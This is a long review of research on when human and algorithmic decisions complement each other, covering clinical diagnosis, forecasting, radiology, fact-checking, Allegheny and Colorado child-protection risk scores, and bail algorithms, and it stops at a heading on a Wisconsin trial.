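Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether a clinician's first answer, the model's answer and the final answer were right, which gives eight possible combinations. They define two conditions. Human correction holds if, when the clinician disagrees with the model and keeps their first answer, that answer is right more often than the model's. Algorithmic correction holds if, when the clinician switches to the model's answer, that answer is right more often than the clinician's first one.

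Suppose that whenever the clinician and the model agree, their shared answer is final. The clinician can then change the model's answer only by insisting on her own, which fixes an error if she is right and can introduce one if she is wrong. Human correction therefore means that the pair is more accurate than the model. By the same reasoning, algorithmic correction means that the pair is more accurate than the clinician. The pair outperforms both exactly when both conditions hold. If the model is more accurate than the clinician, human correction is enough, since a pair that beats the model also beats the clinician.

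Campagner and colleagues tested these conditions on data from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table gives their accuracy figures, along with totals for corrections and spoilt answers calculated from their counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Together | Model errors put right | Right answers spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
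| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

In the last three studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the model to begin with, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. In the first four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and their changes made it worse. The meta-analysis found the same pattern. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists corrected 66% of the model's errors but also changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. To improve on the model, they needed to keep that second figure below about 16%.

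In the spinal X-ray study, the orthopaedists sometimes changed their answer even when the model had agreed with it. In these cases, they corrected a wrong answer 10 times and abandoned a right one 16 times. The pair still gained because the orthopaedists settled most disagreements correctly. Campagner and colleagues extended their theorem to cover such cases. The pair is more accurate than either alone if the net gain from settling disagreements exceeds any net loss from abandoning agreed answers. The X-ray study used only 12 images and seven orthopaedists, so the nine-point gain may not appear elsewhere.

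They call the pattern in the first four studies a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model can keep the pair from doing better because people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But their own counts suggest the opposite. In the knee MRI study, radiologists 238 times kept a wrong answer when the model was right, and only 21 times gave up a right answer when the model was wrong. In all four studies, the first mistake was at least five times as common as the second. These clinicians lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. The trap may owe more to the model's accuracy than to people's psychology, since a stronger model leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to overturn.

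The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. Campagner and colleagues recommend asking people for their own answer first, so that they don't accept the model's answer too easily. All seven studies already did this, and it may have made the clinicians more attached to their first answers. Two of their other suggestions fit the counts better. A system could show how reliable it is on each case, and clinicians could practise on examples of its errors to learn when it fails. The evidence is limited, because none of the seven studies was a controlled test of the theory and five used a simulated AI. The two studies that used a real AI tool, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both produced gains.

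### When nobody knows how good the model is

The clinical researchers knew which answers were right, but someone using a new model on a new problem often doesn't, and may have no record of how the model performs on it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a perfectly rational person in this position can be sure that using the AI will improve her estimates. She can compare the AI's predictions with her own as often as she likes, because predictions are easy to get, but she doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth.

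If she did know, any new information in the AI's prediction would help her. She could work out which part of its prediction she could not have guessed from her own, and adjust her estimate by the right amount. Otherwise, she may not even know whether to raise or lower her estimate. Suppose the AI's prediction for a project is more optimistic than she expected. The prediction may reflect something good about the project that she missed, or the AI may share her tendency to be too optimistic, but more strongly.

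Byun and Wilder show that she can be sure of a gain if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as hers. When the errors do tend to go together, the conditions are stricter. Let δ be the weakest connection between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, measured as a covariance. Let γ be the strongest covariance she considers possible between the AI's errors and her own, and let n be the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. In their basic model, she can be sure of a gain only if

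γ < δ × n.

If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in her estimates is noise, γ has to be below 0.2. If she is a better forecaster and only a tenth is noise, γ has to be below 0.04. So the range of γ in which an AI of unknown quality is safe to use is narrower for an expert than for a novice. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, because the AI becomes worth using mainly where the person forecasts poorly.

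They then compared the errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, language models from 2025, with people's errors. On ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, the errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. On predictions about 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is probably unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Even so, neither result gives the person the guarantee she wants.

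Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models disagree with people in useful ways, for example by telling them to reason against the prevailing view. Of the 12 combinations of instruction and task, only the contrarian instruction on the social science predictions turned a positive correlation negative, moving it from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own average squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the error of the combined forecast fell slightly, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. A theoretical paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), reaches the related conclusion that training an AI to supply what people lack can make the pair more accurate even if the AI itself gets no more accurate.

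### Giving each case to one party

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful tests of whether professionals can combine a model's information with their own. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was trained on more than 200,000 X-rays but no clinical histories, so the radiologists sometimes had information that it lacked.

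The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Confident predictions improved their accuracy, and uncertain ones reduced it.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen, although both came partly from the same image. The first mistake wastes some of the AI's information, but in the researchers' model only the second can by itself make the radiologists less accurate than they were without help. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist think that the odds of disease are 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI detects the same shadow and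 also reports 75%. If she had started from even odds and the two estimates were independent, she could multiply their odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But both estimates are based on the same shadow, so the probability is still 75%. A doctor who relied on the 90% figure and would operate only above 80% would operate by mistake.

This explains how assigning each case to either the person or the model can work better than combining their judgements. The next table gives invented figures for 600 cases where the model's confidence is high and 400 where it is low.

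| Who decides | Right when the model is confident | Right when the model is unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 97% | 65% | 84.2% |
| The person, without the model | 85% | 80% | 83.0% |
| The person, with the model | 93% | 78% | 87.0% |
| The model if confident, otherwise the person without it | 97% | 80% | 90.2% |

The person with the model beats either party alone, so this pair achieves complementarity. But she sometimes overrules the model when its confidence is high, and its advice slightly misleads her when its confidence is low. Dividing the cases between them avoids both losses. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Taking the cost of radiologists' time into account, they found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their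 own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help, so training might change the best arrangement.

Two theoretical papers examine how the division of work should change as a model improves. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* recommends hiding a weak AI's predictions from people, showing them once the AI is good enough to help, and automating once it is stronger still. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the point at which to automate depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is moderate, the AI should decide alone only once it is better than the person by some margin, because she still adds information. If the overlap is nearly complete, it should decide alone as soon as it is more accurate than she is. Both papers assume that people keep double-counting the information they share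 with the AI.

### When to automate and when to show the prediction

These models compare the AI and the person over a whole task. An organisation can also choose case by case, using the AI's confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to do this without a theory of how people think. The method uses a single curve, V(x), which gives the share of cases that people get right when the AI tells them the probability of a "yes" is x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The organisation should automate the cases where V(x) is lower than that.

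Suppose an AI says that a statement has a 95% chance of being true. If its probabilities are calibrated, deciding automatically would be right 95% of the time. The organisation should automate these decisions if people who see the AI's prediction are right only 88% of the time. When the AI gives a 60% chance and people who see it are right 70% of the time, people should decide. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than automation, because she could always copy the AI. Real people don't always know when to copy it, so comparing their accuracy with the AI's is useful.

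Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried this on fact-checking. In the first stage, online participants judged 30 statements each while seeing the probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading language model when the experiment ran in mid-2024. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x) and predict how five policies would perform. In the second stage, participants judged 40 more statements each, eight under each policy. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results.

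The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's predictions. Hiding the predictions in those cases worked about equally well, so most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and very little came from people and the AI working on the same case. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's prediction clearly helped, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact probability.

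As in the radiology experiment, people gave the AI too little weight, but apparently for a different reason. The fact-checkers responded to the AI's information about as much as they should have, but overestimated how reliable their own information was. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, though this had little effect on their accuracy. So people may need to learn how often they are wrong themselves, as well as how reliable the AI is.

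Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and estimated the best policy again. People would still decide a substantial share of the cases, though a much smaller one than before, and the expected gain over letting the AI decide everything was negligible. Instead of running a new experiment, the researchers assumed that people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o, which may be wrong if people learn that the newer model is better. The participants were also untrained members of the public. Experts with private information, like the radiologists who had seen a patient's history, might still improve a very accurate model's predictions.

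Automating the confident cases also means that nobody reviews them. If an AI is right in 98% of the cases it decides alone, the errors in the other 2% go uncaught, and one of them could be very costly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky allow the designer to aim for something other than accuracy, so a bank could aim for the lowest expected cost, as in the earlier example.

An organisation also has to check who benefits from a gain in accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and a model together can do better overall while making more errors about a particular group of people, which the overall figure will not show.

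Nearly all of these tasks have a correct answer. A hotel review is genuine or fake, and a bird belongs to one species or another. The radiology experiment comes closest to lacking one, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five specialists as their standard, so "accuracy" in their results means agreement with that panel. The specialists could settle whether an X-ray probably showed disease, but they could not settle in the same way whether a 15% chance of it justifies the worry and expense of another scan.

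## Child-protection calls: screeners and faulty risk scores

When a teacher or neighbour reports a family, a child-protection agency has to decide what to do, and here too a probability doesn't settle the choice. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a predictive model for these reports since August 2016. For about the first year and a half, a technical fault gave its staff some wrong scores, which let researchers study whether people notice when a model is wrong.

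### From a phone call to a score

The model is called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff use it. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker runs the tool only after making this recommendation, then passes the report and its score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse, so the score can affect only the remaining reports.

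The version in use until late 2018 combined two models. One estimated the chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the county trained both models on its reports from 2010 to 2014. For the children and adults in each report, the inputs covered demographics, earlier contact with child protection, use of public welfare, criminal justice records and behavioural health records.

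The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score that any child in the report gets from either model. In that first version, staff had to investigate if the removal model gave a score of 18 or more, unless a supervisor approved an exception.

Anyone with the county's records can test the removal model by counting how many children at each score later went into foster care, but they can't determine from those counts alone whether the default should start at 18. An investigation can frighten a family and expose it to further intervention, but it can also give the family access to services. A county that worried more about intrusion could start the default at 19 and still accept every prediction. Allegheny's managers made a judgement in advance when they chose 18, much as the bank's managers did when they set the cost of blocking an honest customer.

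Even the testable half is hard to test cleanly, because the agency's decision can change the outcome. If an investigator finds help for a struggling parent and the child stays at home, the high score looks like a false alarm.

### A year and a half of wrong scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model's inputs. They sometimes returned zero instead of the real value, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the score staff had seen with the one the model should have produced. In their study, a "wrong" score is one that the software miscalculated, which was not necessarily a worse guide to what later happened to the child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

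Screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score would trigger the default, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The table shows how they responded when the displayed score was wrong.

| What the screen showed | Reports counted | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
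| Default to investigate | All | 66% |
| Default to investigate | Those where the default was a mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those whose score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | About 30% |

Screeners did best when the score was too low. Reports that should have triggered the default were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later outcomes also supported the screeners' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others.

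Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated these reports less often than correctly scored ones only in the highest band, and even there they investigated 57% of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake. The difference may arise because a caller's account can easily supply a reason to visit a family but rarely proves that a child is safe. The default also made it harder for screeners not to investigate.

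The fault did not affect reports at random, which makes these comparisons less convincing than they look. A false zero changes the score more for a family with a long record than for one with no record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper, compared reports with the same correct score while allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Its estimates imply that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If screeners had only been correcting for the fault, the odds would have been equal. These families probably differed in some way that even the correct score missed, and screeners may have responded to that without noticing anything odd about the displayed score.

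The follow-up also found a slight automation bias. Among reports with the same correct score, a mistaken default roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, but the estimate was too imprecise to meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

### What the screeners knew

Screeners had heard or read what the caller reported that day, while the model used only past records. Screeners could also open those records. The fault had corrupted the values used to calculate the score but not the database, so a screener who looked up the parent wrongly scored as having no earlier reports would have found those reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access contributed a great deal to the result. They add that the screeners had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read a family's history without a score.

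Interviews give some idea of how staff combined these sources. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that workers' reliance on the tool depended on their knowledge of circumstances it did not capture, their beliefs about its abilities compared with their own, pressure from their organisation over how they used it, and their awareness that it predicted something other than what they were trying to decide. A supervisor who overrides a score of 19 may therefore accept the number, like the bank employee described earlier, but think a visit would do no good because a colleague saw the family two weeks ago.

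### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies show that screeners departed from the scores, but not whether the tool made children better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this in a large Colorado county with a similar tool, built by a team that included Allegheny's developers. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly assigned the households of 4,681 reported children to two groups. Staff could see scores for one group but not the other. Teams of about five people discussed each report until they agreed. They didn't have to consult the score, and no score triggered a default decision.

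The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the agency would remove the child within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model did not use race or the current allegation.

Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records, which the agency does not control. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard. An index that averaged six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which did meet the standard. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the index. Visits that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment were too rare to show whether they had changed.

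The improvement came from choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than from following the scores. Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and seeing the score did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when it had not. The children the team decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards if it had seen a score.

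The teams may have been judging how much a visit would reduce harm, whereas the model predicts the chance of removal. Suppose a team has two reports and can send only one investigator. One child has a 40% chance of removal, but someone visited last month, and another visit would cut the risk of serious harm only from 20% to 19%. The other child has a 10% chance of removal and a new bruise, and a visit would cut the risk of serious harm from 12% to 6%. The team should visit the second child if it wants to prevent the most harm, even though the first has the higher score.

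The benefit of a visit is also a fact that someone could try to predict, though the prediction is harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened to the same child without the visit. So when screeners depart from a removal score, they may be better at predicting something else, such as the visit's benefit, as well as making a value judgement. How much intrusion a family should bear to reduce a child's risk by six percentage points remains a value judgement.

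The discussion notes partly support this explanation. When teams could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and, for children with higher scores, whether a problem was new or old. The gains were also concentrated in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed the team to think about the current report. They can't rule out that any reminder of that history would have worked as well as the score.

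The trial provides weaker evidence that people improved on the algorithm. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Under realistic assumptions about the benefit of an investigation, teams with the tool did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later hospital records were far worse than average when teams worked without the tool, but close to average when they had it. Teams with the tool had already found most of the children in danger, so requiring them to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added many investigations for little gain.

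### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Discretion could make decisions less fair if screeners overrode scores more readily for some families than for others. To examine this, Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions in Allegheny with those that would have resulted from following the tool alone. They first reported that following the tool alone would have led to an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with a gap of 9 points when staff used the tool. The county then sent corrected data, and the team published new figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table uses those figures, and its last row comes from the team's counts of children whose scores should have triggered the default.

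| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, at scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, at the default threshold | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The gap was roughly the same whether or not staff had the tool, so the main finding is that staff prevented the tool from widening it. Following the tool alone at a threshold of 15 would have meant investigating more children overall, which complicates the comparison. At the default threshold, it would have meant investigating far fewer children than staff did, but the gap would still have been larger.

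A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't always fairer. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but their data could not show which decisions were more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and the team withdrew its claim that either was better. The measure of accuracy was also doubtful, because it counted an investigation as correct only if the agency later removed the child or someone soon reported the child again. A visit that solved a family's problem therefore counted as a mistake.

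Staff investigated many Black children whom the tool alone would have left out, so they were not simply adjusting the scores by race. In interviews, they described looking at the whole report and allowing for the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the team, gives the example of a worker who was checking records only for signs of drug abuse and saw no relevance in a prison term from ten years earlier. If one group has more old convictions than another, a screener who ignores them narrows the gap that a model counting them would produce, whether or not she intends to.

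In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that the score may have reduced unequal treatment. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so this result needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Objections and the county's answers

Critics object that removal from home is an agency decision, not a measure of abuse. If the agency has removed children too readily from certain families, a model trained on its records will give similar families high scores, and later removals will make those scores look accurate. Allegheny County's own descriptions of its tool blur this distinction. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) described the tool as predicting foster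 care placement. The Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years".

The tool's designers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. The Colorado trial gives this choice some independent support, since children with higher scores had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment. So a score can carry information about harm even when the agency's past decisions have shaped it, but the trial does not show how much of the score reflects harm and how much reflects the agency's habits.

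A related objection is that county records cover some families more than others. They hold a lot about families that use public services, but may hold nothing about a family that pays for private counselling. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), earlier research argued that this over-surveillance becomes part of tools such as Allegheny's. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were no more likely to follow high scores for families in poorer neighbourhoods. This is reassuring about the screeners, but it can't show whether the scores themselves were fair.

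The county introduced a second version of the tool in late 2018. Cheng and colleagues report that this version dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. It kept other records that poorer families are more likely to have, so the change reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The county also commissioned outside reviews. An ethical analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. That reason is less persuasive to critics who think removal is the wrong outcome to predict. An evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince found mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose for children whom staff investigated but may have fallen slightly for the others, and racial gaps in investigation rates narrowed while racial gaps in accuracy may have widened.

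Some critics also fear that a county short of money will let the tool decide alone. Allegheny County says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The findings on disparities give the county a reason to keep it that way, since the tool alone would have produced a larger gap. Not all families oppose such tools. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which both families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses.

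As of 2026, the county's website still describes the tool as in use, and the county has advised other places considering one. The studies of wrong scores and racial gaps cover decisions made before the second version came into use, so they don't show how well screeners now catch that version's mistakes.

### Noticing that a model has gone wrong

Screeners in Allegheny could catch wrong scores because they had information that the fault did not affect. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the tool had listed its inputs beside each score, a screener might have spotted an input wrongly recorded as zero. But she might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. She would then have repeated the model's mistake, because a useful check needs a source that doesn't pass through the same software.

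A reviewer also has to know what the score leaves out. At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly recalled that their tool summarised a family's history and did not measure every future danger. A team that knows this has a reason to investigate when a child has a low score but a fresh injury.

Agencies may lose skill at deciding without a score as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. Following the scores more closely is not necessarily worse, since the senior workers may have been overriding good scores, and overrides help only if they fix more errors than they introduce. But staff need practice at reaching their own view if they are to catch faulty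 scores. In Allegheny, caseworkers make a recommendation before they run the tool, which gives them a chance to practise.

Staff also need the authority and time to act on their doubts. Requiring a supervisor's approval may prevent careless overrides, but it also discourages correct ones. The county could have asked staff for a written reason whether or not they chose to investigate, so that investigating a family because of a doubtful high score took as much explanation as not investigating.

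Still, the fault continued for more than a year while the screeners corrected individual decisions. A person who sees one surprisingly low score can't tell whether it is an oddity or one of hundreds. To find the cause, someone has to collect such cases from across the office, or regularly recalculate a sample of scores from the original records and compare them with what staff saw. Recalculating the scores would have exposed the false zeros without anyone having to decide which families deserved a visit.

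## Bail decisions: judges and predicted risk

Bail judges face a problem similar to the one Allegheny's screeners face, usually with less time. In most of the United States, a person accused of a crime first appears before a judge one or two days after arrest, and the judge decides whether to release or detain them while the case continues. Crystal Yang of Harvard Law School writes that these decisions affect about 11 million people a year, and that in many places a hearing lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes.

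*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that many states use algorithms to predict a defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. The judge has to weigh that risk against the harm of detaining an unconvicted person, who may lose a job or a home as a result.

A score may also predict something other than what worries the court. Ramey (2020), in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, describes a Brooklyn hearing for a man accused of choking his ex-girlfriend. The prosecutor asked for bail of $15,000, and the man had an earlier felony conviction involving the same woman. His lawyer pointed to a score of 25 out of 25 for the likelihood that he would come to court. That score, even if perfectly accurate, did not measure the danger to her.

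The law partly determines which outcomes judges should consider. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the city's judges as deciding based on whether defendants would fail to appear. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the law directs judges to release most defendants while keeping both missed court dates and new crimes low. Neither rule sets how high the risk must be to justify jail, so someone still has to decide that.

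### A simulation with New York's cases

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that judges had at the hearing. They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail. In the simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

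Suppose a city jails 1,000 people and has 100 crimes by people it released. At the upper limits of these gains, the algorithm would let it keep jailing 1,000 people and have about 75 crimes, or jail 581 and still have 100. The city would have to choose between these results or settle on something in between.

These figures are hard to verify because of a problem called selective labels. The court learns what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed. The records show how released men with similar charges and histories behaved, but the judge may have jailed this one because he threatened a witness during the hearing. If so, comparing him with those men makes him look safer than he is.

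Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved by using the near-random way in which courts assign cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. A researcher, who knows how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, can let the algorithm pick ten of them to jail. The two judges see similar defendants, so if the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm chose the extra ten better than the strict judge did. This comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed.

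Missing outcomes affect both how well an algorithm learns and how well researchers can test it. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used New York's assignment of judges to correct for the missing outcomes. Their new algorithms predicted misconduct more accurately, and the correction also let the researchers measure and remove racial or other unjustified gaps in how the algorithms treated defendants.

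### When a sensible decision looks like an error

A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a goal that the algorithm leaves out. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs. Suppose a judge rates the harm of a missed court date at 100, on a scale that also measures the harm of detention. She sees two kinds of defendant. One is a mother whose children would go into care if she were jailed, and the other is a man with no dependants.

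| Defendant | Chance of missing court | Expected cost of release | Cost of detention | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 30% | 30 | 40 | Release |
| Man without dependants | 20% | 20 | 15 | Detain |

If the judge hears 100 cases of each kind, she releases the mothers and detains the men, and about 30 mothers miss court. An algorithm that counted only missed dates would detain the mothers and release the men. The jail would hold the same number of people, and only 20 defendants would miss court. But the judge knew every risk exactly, and by her own payoffs the algorithm's choice is worse, because it raises the loss per pair of cases from 45 to 60. A researcher who looked only at the jail population and the number of missed dates would mistakenly conclude that she had chosen the wrong people.

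A judge who predicts badly can use the same reasoning as an excuse, claiming afterwards that she had other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked some goals that judges might plausibly have. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and it was possible to achieve these reductions while also reducing racial disparities. So concern about violence or racial inequality is unlikely to explain why the judges did worse. A goal that nobody recorded could still explain some decisions.

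Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be much higher.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law reduces the problem by limiting the goals a judge may pursue. Judges there can consider a defendant's circumstances only if they affect the risk of misconduct. A judge could consider the mother's children if having them made her more likely to return to court, but could not consider how her detention would harm them. A judge who released her to spare them would be making an error by the law's standard, even if many people thought the decision was right.

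### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm at the same release rate, to separate judges who disagree with the algorithm's predictions from judges who simply prefer to release more or fewer people. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Leniency alone therefore doesn't make a judge look inaccurate.

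The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, judges who release 70% see misconduct by 8% of those they release. Judges who release 80% see 9%, and judges who release 90% see 10%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an expected misconduct rate of 11% if the algorithm released everyone below the cutoff. The estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. The researchers tried several other ways of extending it, including one that gave only upper and lower limits, and got similar results.

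On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides no better than random choices. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the 2025 journal version of their paper.

A court couldn't easily identify the better judges from their biographies. They resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and they were spread evenly across lenient and strict judges. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

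The difference seems to come from how judges use information the first algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the information the first one had. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, probably because they learned something useful from the hearing. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so they would have made better decisions if they had kept to their usual habits and ignored whatever else they noticed.

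The weaker judges made some systematic mistakes. They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to aggravating risk factors that predict a lot. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

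In a survey, Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what they considered when requiring money bail. The weaker judges gave much more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. This fits the researchers' suggestion that weaker judges may misjudge who can afford bail, and so release some high-risk defendants while keeping some low-risk ones in jail.

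The better judges were also much more likely to order treatment or counselling as a condition of release. These conditions make the decision more complex by giving the judge options beyond simple release and detention. An algorithm that recommends only release or detention doesn't show whether a defendant who tends to miss court would come if he received treatment for addiction. The private information may be most useful for choosing among these extra options, though the study doesn't test that directly.

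### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

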